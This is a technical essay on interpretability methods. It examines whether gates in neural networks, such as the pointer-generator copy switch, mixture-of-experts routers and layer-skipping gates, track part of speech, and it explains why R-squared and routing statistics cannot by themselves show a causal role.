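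The regression does not quite test the hypothesis that motivates it. When the summarizer has just produced "old" and will produce "car" next, the gate can respond to the category of "old", because the vector for "old" is one of its inputs. The summarizer has not chosen "car" yet, so the gate can respond at most to a forecast of the next word's category. Putting the previous word's tag into the regression would test the hypothesis directly, but Wilber and colleagues report no such fit.

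The current tag can still act as a proxy for the previous one, because tags follow each other in regular patterns. Suppose there are only two classes of word, a gate has a correlation of 0.8 with the class of the previous word, and the rest of the gate's variation is noise. If the classes of neighboring words have a correlation of 0.6, the gate's correlation with the current word's class is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The current word's class then explains 23% of the variance by itself. If the regression also includes the previous word's class, the coefficient on the current word's class falls to zero.

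Brain research has run into the same problem. Some studies use a language model's vector for a word to predict a listener's brain activity from just before the word begins, and treat success as a sign that the brain predicted the word. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues argue in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that correlations between neighboring words can produce this result even if the listener's brain is responding only to words it has already heard.

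### Different causes, the same R-squared

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions such regressions allow. They distinguish experiments in which the condition comes before the brain activity, such as a sound in one ear, from those in which it comes after, such as a hand movement. They call predicting brain activity from a later movement "anti-causal" because it goes from effect to cause.

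When two variables are statistically dependent, either may affect the other, or something else may affect both. If an experimenter assigns sounds at random and brain activity depends on them, the sounds must affect the brain. An experimenter can't assign a person's own hand movements at random, so a dependence between those movements and brain activity remains ambiguous. The tag of "car" is like the hand movement, while the tag of "old" is more like the sound, because a researcher can feed the decoder any previous word.

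To see how little R-squared reveals about the cause, take an invented set of 100 tokens, of which 50 are names. The gate is 0.1 at 40 of the names and at 10 of the other words, and 0.9 everywhere else. It averages 0.26 on names and 0.74 on other words, and the name label has an R-squared of 0.36. Any of these four processes would produce these numbers on average:

| Causal structure | How it could produce the numbers |
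|---|---|
| Previous word → gate | Half the previous words are titles such as "Mr", and names follow titles and nothing else. The gate is 0.1 after 80% of titles and 20% of other words. |
| Gate ← forecast → word | The hidden state contains a forecast of a name at half the steps, and the forecast always comes true. The gate is 0.1 for 80% of forecast names and 20% of other forecasts. |
| Gate → word | The gate is 0.1 at half the steps, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Copying produces a name 80% of the time, and generating does so 20% of the time. |
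| Gate ← predictability → word | Half the steps have an obvious continuation in the article. At those steps the gate is 0.1 in 90% of cases and the word is a name in 87.5%, independently of each other. At the other steps the figures are 10% and 12.5%. |

The coefficient is the same in all four cases. Neither more data nor a test on new summaries would distinguish them, because each process would keep producing the same relationship.

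In the pointer-generator, the gate affects the choice of word by design. Suppose that at a certain kind of step the vocabulary distribution gives the full stop a probability of 0.9 and the copy distribution gives it 0.05. Suppose also that $p_{gen}$ is 0.1 at half of these steps and 0.9 at the other half, for reasons unrelated to punctuation. By the mixture equation, the full stop's final probability is 0.135 in the first half and 0.815 in the second. If the program drew its words at random from the mixture, $p_{gen}$ would average 0.79 over the steps that produced a full stop and 0.24 over the rest. A regression of $p_{gen}$ on the full-stop tag would then have an R-squared of 0.46, although the gate did not respond to punctuation.

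Names outside the vocabulary are a more extreme case. Their final probability is $1-p_{gen}$ times the attention on them, so they become less likely as the gate rises and impossible when it reaches 1. Some of the negative coefficient for proper nouns could therefore arise because a low gate makes these names more likely to appear in the output.

Wilber and colleagues' experiment shows that the gate affects which words appear in the summary. When they kept $p_{gen}$ at 0.75 or above, "contract" became "deal", and a sentence that had begun with "sterling" began with "the 20-year-old". The first change keeps the same part-of-speech tag, but the second replaces a proper noun with a determiner. Differences later in a summary are harder to interpret because each changed word also changes the input to the next step.

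The gate and the word also have common causes by design, since $s_t$ and $h^*_t$ influence both. Anything that these vectors reflect could link the gate to a tag. One candidate is position in the sentence, because See and colleagues noticed high values of $p_{gen}$ at the beginnings of sentences, where some tags are more common. Another is word frequency, because rare words are more often names and are harder for the vocabulary distribution to produce. The 0.593 for part of speech probably combines several of these influences, in proportions that the regression cannot determine.

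### A perfect fit without grammar

The copy switch's own formula fits its log-odds perfectly. The formula has 1,153 parameters: 512 weights for the context vector, 512 for the decoder's state (256 each for its output and memory cell), 128 for the previous word, and one constant.

The log-odds are a sum of one term for each input vector and the constant, so the formula can split any gate value exactly by source. The average $p_{gen}$ at full stops, 0.915, has log-odds of about 2.4, and the average over all tokens, 0.204, has log-odds of about −1.4. For any two tokens with these values, the formula gives the share of the 3.7-point difference that comes from the article by way of attention, from the decoder's state and from the previous word. This correctly describes the last stage of the computation, but the description is not in terms of punctuation, names or clauses. The coordinates are also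 not unique, because multiplying the 1,152 input numbers by any invertible matrix gives 1,152 new numbers that fit just as perfectly with different coefficients.

A perfect fit doesn't even require the right order of events. Rearranging the mixture equation gives

$$p_{gen}=\frac{P(w)-P_{copy}(w)}{P_{vocab}(w)-P_{copy}(w)}$$

for any word to which the two distributions give different probabilities. In the full-stop example with the higher gate, this is (0.815 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.9. The formula recovers the gate without error from the final probability $P(w)$, which is a consequence of the gate and so cannot be what set it.

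For prediction, only the size of the errors matters, and this backward formula is as good as the forward one. A description is a short account of where the gate tends to be high or low in a body of text. Wilber and colleagues' coefficients provide one, with low values at names and sums of money and high values at punctuation. A mechanism is an account of which things, if changed, would change the gate. The formula with 1,153 parameters meets that standard for the final stage, although it is useless as a short description. *The right tool for the right question* (2017) makes a similar distinction for brain research. It treats regressions in either direction as descriptions of observed data and recommends causal methods for causal questions.

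Prediction can also mean knowing the gate's value in advance, while the program is running. The current word's tag can't help with this, because the gate has already acted by the time the tag exists. The 59% measures how well tags account for the gate's values in finished summaries.

Such a description can be useful even without a mechanism. It reduces several hundred thousand gate values to a few dozen coefficients with familiar names, and an editor checking machine-written summaries could use it to decide where to look for words that might not come from the article. It would mislead the editor only if they assumed that changing a word's tag would change how the summarizer treats it.

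### Forecasts of the next word

A causal reading can still be consistent with everything above about timing. A network may represent a word's category before producing the word, and the gate may respond to that representation. The word's tag in the finished summary would then be a good record, made later, of something that was present when the gate's value was computed.

The English articles "a" and "an" provide good evidence for forecasts of this kind. The right choice depends on the first sound of the next word, which a language model has not yet written when it chooses the article. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state that chooses the article to the hidden state one step later, which predicts the word after it.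 In the best layers, the top five words they decoded through this map included the actual next word about 90% of the time.

Kim and Lee then tested whether the models use the forecast. They had already found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as "hour" and "university". They carried this direction back through the map and set the hidden state's value along it to the level typical of the other article. At the best layer in each model, this reversed about 84% to 90% of the article choices.

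A regression that predicted "an" from the sound of the next word would also use a later fact to predict an earlier decision, but here the later fact is a proxy for a forecast that does influence the decision. The success rates may be lower in ordinary text, though, because Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the following word.

The evidence on part of speech in LSTMs, the type of network in the summarizer, looks weaker at first. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained LSTMs to predict tags from a set of 36. Accuracy was 95% for the word the network had just read but only 51% for the next word, compared with 14% when the training labels were randomly shuffled. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) similarly found that the hidden states used to predict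 a word contain much less information about it than the states that have received it. But those predictive states reflected the meaning that suited the context better than they reflected the word's own vector. Aina and colleagues suggest that the context often makes it clear that a noun is coming, even when it doesn't show which noun. However, their network read the text on both sides of the missing word, which a summarizer writing from left to right cannot do.

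The 51% figure is probably too low for the summarizer. Saphra and Lopez predicted the tags of text that people had written, whereas the summarizer generates its own next word, often by continuing a sentence from the article. If it always chose the most probable word, the article and the summary so far would fully determine that word. Beam search weakens this dependence only slightly. Information about the next tag is therefore almost certainly available when the decoder computes $p_{gen}$, but the gate's weights may not respond to it.

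Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a hidden state can contain information that the model barely uses from that state. They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and tried to predict the final word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break. This worked in large models from all three families they tested. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models continued to use the rhyme word itself. The 63% is imprecise, since it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is large.

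*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if an internal feature encodes the future token and also influences what the model writes. For the copy switch, the corresponding claim would be that the hidden state encodes the next word's category and that this encoding influences $p_{gen}$. This would require looking only one token ahead, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before a model's output mainly concerns the next few tokens.

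### Evidence for a forecast

A simple check is to replace each feature with one that uses only earlier words. The tags of the previous two or three words could stand in for the current tag, and the number of phrases still open could stand in for root distance. If these features predicted $p_{gen}$ nearly as well as the originals, the gate could be responding to the text so far. If adding the current tag still raised R-squared substantially, there would be two main explanations to separate. The gate could reflect a forecast of the current word, or it could influence which word is produced.

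The summarizer's own distributions offer a way to separate them. For each tag $k$, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all the words that usually have that tag:

$$q_{vocab}(k)=\sum_{w:\,\text{tag}(w)=k}P_{vocab}(w)$$

The same sum over the copy distribution gives $q_{copy}(k)$. Both sums are forecasts of the next tag from inside the model, and neither depends on $p_{gen}$ at that step. If they predicted the gate about as well as the actual tags do, the association could be explained without the gate affecting the word. If adding the actual tag greatly improved the prediction, such an effect would be more likely, although the tag could also be picking up differences between particular words. Wilber and colleagues recorded both distributions at every step, so this test would need no new runs of the model.

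A researcher could also train a classifier to predict the next tag from $s_t$ and $h^*_t$, but this needs a careful comparison. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates why with a test of whether a language model represents the paths it doesn't take in a simple text world. In an early version of the test, identifying the chosen path could be enough to work out the other one by elimination. After a redesign removed this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Sion concludes only that this test did not detect such representations, not that the model lacks them. For the copy switch, the classifier should have to beat another that sees only the article and the preceding words as text. Otherwise, the classifier itself may be working out the tag from traces of those words.

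Suppose the classifier passes and its evidence for a coming full stop lies along a direction $d$ in the decoder's state $s_t$. The gate's formula then implies that moving $s_t$ by one unit along $d$, with the other inputs fixed, changes the log-odds of $p_{gen}$ by exactly $w_s\cdot d$, where $w_s$ holds the gate's weights for that state. If that product is near zero, the state contains the forecast but the gate does not directly respond to it there.

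One can also remove the gate's effect on the word entirely by running the trained model on new articles and feeding it a human-written summary word by word, as in training. Every word is then fixed in advance, so a high gate cannot make a full stop appear. If $p_{gen}$ were still high just before the human writer's full stops, the cause would have to lie in the article and the preceding words, as the forecast explanation requires. The gate averages much higher in this setting than on the model's own summaries, so the R-squared would not be directly comparable with 0.593, but the sizes and signs of the tag coefficients would still be informative.

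## Routers in mixture-of-experts models

When a mixture-of-experts model routes the word "car", the word is already part of its input. The tag in a router study therefore describes an input to the gate, so the timing problem of the copy switch mostly disappears. Some of it remains because a tag can depend on later words. Routers also present a difficulty that the copy switch does not, because they select among many experts at every layer.

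### From scores to a choice

According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, normally use the linear router described earlier, which has one list of weights per expert.

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two of them per token, and gives one token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax function raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The router keeps the two largest values and sets the others to zero. Many models then rescale those two to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

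The cutoff makes the expert weights jump. If the third score rose from 0.5 to just above 1.0, the third expert's weight would go from 0 to about 0.27, and the second expert's weight would fall to 0. A linear model cannot reproduce this jump, even though the scores are linear in the hidden state.

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a shrinking group of experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, compare two ways of balancing the load. The older one adds a penalty to the training objective:

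$$L_{balance}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of a batch's assignments that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average softmax value before the cutoff. The penalty equals 1 when every expert has the same load and grows when a few experts have both high $f_i$ and high $P_i$.

The newer method adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. Training raises the bias of an expert that receives too few tokens and lowers it for one that receives too many. The router picks experts by their adjusted scores but weights them by their original scores. In the example, a bias of 0.6 for the third expert would lift its score to 1.1 and give it the second expert's place, even though the token is the same. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* combines this method with a slight penalty on extreme imbalance within a single text.

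Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in balancing method, one using a penalty and the other using biases. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between different experts' weights was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) The penalty makes the experts' weights more similar because it adjusts all of them on every token, including those of experts that did not process the token. The balancing method therefore affects how sharply a router can distinguish between tokens.

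They also built a router with no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each new token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to its hidden state. This router balanced the load better than either trained router, and the model using it predicted text only slightly worse. Much of what a router learns therefore seems to be a grouping of similar hidden states.

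### Measuring a choice

OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model with public training data, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so every token produces 1,024 yes/no outcomes, one per expert. The experts' numbers are only labels, so it makes no sense for a regression to treat expert 40 as twice expert 20. A researcher could compute a separate R-squared for each outcome, but R-squared can be very low even when the feature matters, as in the earlier example of verbs and nouns.

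Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, has the opposite weakness. If an expert receives one token in eight, a rule that always predicts "no" is right 87.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of "no":

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ counts the tokens that the rule correctly assigns to the expert, $FP$ those it wrongly assigns to the expert, and $FN$ the expert's tokens that it misses. A rule that always predicts "no" has an F1 score of 0, while one that always predicts "yes" scores $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of test tokens that go to the expert. This is 0.26 when $p$ is 15% but 0.67 when it is 50%, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing $p$.

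Other measures compare whole distributions. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) takes all tokens with a given tag, computes the entropy $H$ of their distribution over the $E$ experts, and reports

$$S=1-\frac{H}{\log_2E}$$

The score is 0 if a tag's tokens spread evenly over the experts and 1 if they all go to one expert. It rises slowly in between. With eight experts, a tag scores only 0.20 if half its tokens go to one expert and the rest spread evenly over the other seven.

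The paper proposes a new router and finds that it scores higher than a standard one on every part of speech compared. The gains are largest for function words such as prepositions, determiners and pronouns. But these classes contain few distinct words, so a router that used only word identity could also score well on them.

### Part of speech in six models

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six models and recorded which experts each token went to. They tagged the tokens with broad classes such as noun, verb and punctuation. When a word was split into several tokens, each token took the word's tag.

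For each tag and layer, Antoine and colleagues ranked the experts by how many tokens with that tag each handled. They then took as many top-ranked experts as the model uses per token and computed the share of the tag's tokens that these experts handled. The table gives this share averaged over tags and layers, along with the share that even routing would produce. The last column gives the accuracy of a small neural network they trained to predict a token's tag from its routing path, the list of experts it visited across all layers.

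| Model | Experts used per token | Share handled by top experts | Share under even routing | Accuracy of tags from paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbrx-base | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| deepseek-moe-16b | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

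When the network saw only the highest-ranked expert in each layer, its accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.88.

In every model, tokens with the same part-of-speech tag concentrate in a few experts, and punctuation concentrates most strongly. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, the top two experts handled 84.5% of punctuation tokens, compared with about 61% for nouns and verbs in their most specialized layers.

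Even routing is an easy baseline to beat, though. If two of Mixtral's eight experts handled half of all tokens regardless of grammar, every tag would have a share of 50%, almost exactly the average in the table. Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of tags with the mix in the whole corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and does not rise merely because an expert receives more tokens. By this measure, some experts do receive an unusual mix of tags. The average over experts ranged from 0.21 in dbrx-base to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the most specialized expert in each layer averaged 1.92. If they used natural logarithms, that is about the score of an expert that received only one tag, when that tag made up 15% of the corpus.

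It is less clear that the routers respond to grammar. Antoine and colleagues tried a rule that gives each word form its most common tag and ignores the context. Its accuracy was 0.91, higher than any their network achieved from routing paths. They rightly note that the network had a harder task, because it saw the path but not the word. But a path can reveal a lot about the word. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, identified the exact token from its path alone 63.1% of the time in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. A network that predicts the tag from the path may therefore be doing so by identifying the word.

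The 0.91 also means that only about 9% of tokens have a tag other than the usual one for their word, and those tokens would provide the best test. If "record" took one path as a noun and another as a verb, the word alone could not explain the difference. Antoine and colleagues do not report results for such words separately, and a router that ignored grammar could still reach high overall accuracy.

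The data split has a related weakness. Two thirds of the tokens were used for training and one third for testing, without keeping words or sentences together, so one piece of "humanities" can appear in the training set and the other in the test set. More importantly, common words appear many times in both sets, so the network can learn that a certain path belongs to "the" and predict "determiner". The reported accuracies show that paths carry information about tags, but not that the relationship extends to new words. Testing that would require keeping every occurrence of some words out of the training set.

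The way the input was encoded may have lowered the accuracies. For Mixtral, the network's input has 64 entries, one for each of the two experts selected in each of 32 layers, which suggests that the entries are the experts' numbers. Those numbers have no meaningful order, so a separate yes/no input for each expert would have made the pattern easier to learn.

In three of the models, removing the first layers from the path made the prediction worse than removing the last ones did. This fits an explanation based on words, because early hidden states are still close to the token's embedding.

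### What similar hidden states imply

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is linear. If $P$ is the router's matrix of weights and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two tokens, then

$$\|Ph_i-Ph_j\|\le\|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i-h_j)\|+\|P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions along which hidden states lie in a given body of text, and $I-\Pi$ keeps the rest. The left side is the difference between the two tokens' router scores. The first term on the right is the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can amplify it. The last term is usually small.

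Suppose two tokens' hidden states differ by 0.1 along the main directions, the router amplifies differences at most threefold, and the last term is negligible. The difference between their score vectors then has length at most 0.3. In the four-expert example, the second and third scores are 0.5 apart, and a change of length 0.3 can close that gap by at most 0.42, so both tokens must go to the same two experts. If the second and third scores were almost equal, a tiny change could swap them, so the bound guarantees similar scores but guarantees similar choices only when the scores are not nearly tied.

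Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use. Their measurements on five models support only sufficiency. Tokens with similar states had similar router scores, but tokens with very different states sometimes did too. A router reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to a few dozen scores, so many differences between states do not affect the scores.

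The bound contains no linguistic term. A router will tend to route nouns similarly if their hidden states are similar, as it will words about medicine or repeated uses of "the". Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. A grammatical tag can therefore influence routing only to the extent that the hidden state reflects it in directions the router responds to.

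The hidden state also reflects context, more so in later layers. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in a passage about programming. The two uses went to mostly the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. OpenMoE's developers had found that their earlier model sends a token to the same experts whatever the context. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training.

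*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model with a different kind of router. In the first two rounds of routing, "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared only 14% of their experts. The paper presents this as proof that the routing follows meaning, but one word in two phrases cannot establish that, because the neighboring words also differ. Still, a rule based only on the current word cannot account for either result.

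Topic also explains only part of the routing. Wang and colleagues compared the experts activated by solutions that 60 reasoning models had written for 30 competition math problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than one model's solutions to two different problems shared. Each model's way of writing apparently affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

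Wang and colleagues found that routing in late layers of gpt-oss-20b differed sharply between processing input and generating text. A difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts as input, but the routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. They suggest that late hidden states reflect the standard opening of the model's answers, and they did not find the same overlap in a model without built-in reasoning. Antoine and colleagues studied only input text, so their results may not hold for text that models generate.

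Load balancing may also make topic less visible than grammar in routing. Wang and colleagues show, in a simplified case, that a balancing penalty pushes the router toward giving every expert the same score for whatever all the hidden states in a batch share, so the shared part affects neither the softmax values nor the choice of experts. A small batch covers few topics, so a router that sent each topic to its own experts would incur a large penalty. The penalty for sending most punctuation to the same few experts is much smaller, because every batch contains punctuation in roughly the usual proportion.

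### Word lists and learned features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features explain routing better than words do. Their autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b represent each hidden state as a combination of 64 or 128 active features out of 131,072. These features come from the network itself, so a good fit with them resembles a good fit with the summarizer's own entropies more than a good fit with an outside parser's tags.

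For each expert, the method picks the 45 features that most strongly favor that expert over its competitors. It gives a language model passages where a feature is active, some where the router picked the expert and some where it did not, and the model describes when the router selects the expert. A second language model uses this description to judge 100 new passages with some tokens marked. In 15 of them, the marked tokens went to the expert, and in the other 85, no token did.

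On gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions reached an average F1 of 0.49. A word lookup reached 0.30, barely above the 0.26 from always answering "yes". On OLMoE-1B-7B, the figures were 0.60 and 0.34.

The lookup is a weak version of the word explanation. It lists the 100 tokens that occur most often with an expert and answers "yes" if any marked token is on the list. Frequent words such as "the" will be on many experts' lists whether or not those experts favor them. When a language model summarized the lists in a sentence or two, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.35, and with pairs of neighboring tokens it rose to 0.42. Whole passages without the autoencoder's features also reached 0.42. On gpt-oss-20b, the features' score of 0.49 is therefore about 0.07 higher than the best alternative, compared with 0.19 higher than the lookup.

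In a separate test, Lasy and colleagues left out the verbal descriptions. They trained a linear classifier for each expert to predict the routing of individual tokens from all the active features, and compared it with predictions from word counts. The average F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b depend heavily on the layer:

| Predictor | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
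| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

At layer 4, two neighboring tokens predict the routing nearly as well as the features do, but by layer 20 the features predict it much better. This agrees with the "apple" experiment, and it means that studying one layer can't establish whether routers follow words. The low score at layer 16 is probably due to the autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden states worst at that layer. A classifier that used the largest values in the hidden state itself scored higher there (0.559).

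Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves many unrelated "micro-domains" rather than one coherent domain. One expert in layer 12 handles words for bruises and other injuries, program code, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Their explanation is that subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

The variety of an expert's work was measured by sorting verbal descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counting how many clusters the expert's top 20 features fell into. Features on one coherent subject would fall into 1 cluster, while randomly assigned features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, which is closer to random than to a single subject but leaves room for some coherence.

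They also tested whether experts specialize in broad topics by running about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts strongly favored one source, but most received tokens from each source in about the same proportion as in the whole corpus.

### Evidence for narrow specialists

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's second layer responds to chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine", and one in its last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. They used one language model to label experts and another to test the labels, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

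That score comes from an easier test. Half of its passages are positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The positive passages are also those where the expert has its strongest effect on the hidden state, not a random sample of the tokens it receives. When Lasy and colleagues ran the same labeling method on their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

Herbst and colleagues also measure specialization without verbal labels. They divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens each expert promotes with its layer's average. The divergence was highest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence of fine-grained specialization. But merging clusters can never increase this kind of divergence, so a finer division will tend to score higher whatever the experts do. The sharp rise in divergence in the late layers, with the number of clusters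 held fixed, is better evidence of specialization.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied what experts contribute rather than how often the router selects them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so each feature's activation is exactly the sum of one part per expert and a constant. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied on average 51% of the experts' positive contributions, although the largest routing weight averaged only 23%.

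For one expert in that layer, 86.7% of the sampled features that it mainly drives concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% for a random sample from the other experts. Another expert specialized in web pages and a third in geometry. A language model sorted the 128 experts into groups and placed 36 under text form, language, or names and identifiers rather than a subject area. Those groups include punctuation and document structure, so grammar and layout account for a substantial part of what the layer does.

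The 86.7% is a share of features, not of tokens. Zhuo and colleagues sampled the features uniformly, so a feature that activates only on a rare Java command counts as much as one that activates on every page. Not every expert has a single theme. Expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health, much like the mixed experts in Lasy and colleagues' work. It most often receives function words such as "the" and "and". The study covers only one model.

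Topic also has some effect on routing. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons within experts. For each domain, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Across six models, experts with unusually many of one domain's neurons also received more of that domain's tokens. As a group, these experts' share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for the others.

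Part of the difference between domains could reflect vocabulary, since Chinese and program code contain many tokens that rarely occur elsewhere. But the difference largely remained when Zhou and colleagues considered only tokens that occur in every domain.

### Which accounts are compatible

The geometric account is compatible with all the others, because words, grammar and topics can affect a router only through the hidden state. It would conflict only with a claim that the router itself contains a rule about nouns or medicine. The word-identity and context accounts are also compatible, since word identity dominates in early layers and context becomes more important later. Topic seems to influence routing without strictly dividing experts by subject. An expert can receive more mathematical text than other experts do and still process much text on other topics.

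Lasy and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues disagree more directly, but load balancing makes it unlikely that a narrow label describes every token an expert receives. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so an expert with an average load receives 12.5% of all tokens. Closing brackets in LaTeX make up far less than that in ordinary text, though the label may still accurately describe where that expert has its largest effect. The same qualification applies to Zhuo and colleagues' Java expert, where the average load is 6.25%. The evidence therefore favors the view that routers select experts for many unrelated uses, while the narrow labels describe what some experts mainly contribute.

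Grammar is the hardest of these explanations to assess. Routing clearly correlates with part of speech, and some experts mainly process punctuation or conjunctions. But Antoine and colleagues would have found much the same results if the routers tracked words and their contexts without grouping them into grammatical classes.

None of these accounts fully predicts routing, as the errors behind the score of 0.49 show. The descriptions based on 64 active features per token had an average recall (the share of positive passages found) of 0.64 and an average precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) of 0.47. At these averages, the second language model would find about 10 of the 15 positive passages for a typical expert and wrongly accept about 11 of the other 85.

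Some of these errors probably come from the language model that does the judging. In a small check, it agreed with human judges 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Longer descriptions would help only slightly, since going from 25 features to 45 raised the score by about 0.03. A more basic limit is that each description covers a single expert, while the router compares experts, so a token can fit one expert's description perfectly and still be sent to others with higher scores.

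## Tests on new text, random networks and arbitrary labels

Some of the published evidence that gates follow grammar does not include an R-squared. Researchers record a gate's values, average them for each word class, and report which classes have high or low averages. The differences between classes are often real, but they may account for little of the gate's variation, and even an untrained network can produce them.

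### Averages by word class

Tran and Bisk (2018), in *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation*, built a translation model that works out links between the words of the source sentence without a parser. At each step, a gate sets how much of this syntactic information reaches the decoder:

$$\hat d_{t-1}=d_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W_g h_{t-1})$$

Here $d_{t-1}$ holds the syntactic information, $h_{t-1}$ is the decoder's hidden state, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate has many values per word, so Tran and Bisk summarized them by the length of the gate vector. This length was greatest when the decoder was about to produce a verb, smaller for nouns, smaller still for function words, and smallest before the end-of-sentence marker.

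Tran and Bisk also counted how often each word class had the highest gate value in its sentence. Verbs did so more often than their frequency would predict. But this count uses only one word from each sentence. Suppose that every sentence has 20 words, including one verb, and that the gate is always 0.61 at the verb and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60 at the other words. The verb has the highest value in every sentence, yet the verb label explains only 15% of the gate's variance.

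In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added gates to existing language models so that some tokens could skip some layers. Each gate scales what an attention or feed-forward layer adds to a token's hidden state. An attention layer combines information from several tokens, while a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The tokens with the lowest average gate values in a layer skip it.

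In their version of Llama-3.2-1B, the start-of-text marker and punctuation had high values. Function words had lower values than content words, but this comparison comes from a single short arithmetic problem. Averaged over a whole test run, prepositions also had lower values than the other classes in the attention layers, but every class had high values in the feed-forward layers.

The differences are small. In attention layer 13, gate values cluster between about 0.68 and 0.70, and a few thousandths separate the tokens that skip the layer from those that don't. This gap is enough for the skipping rule, which uses only the tokens' ranks.

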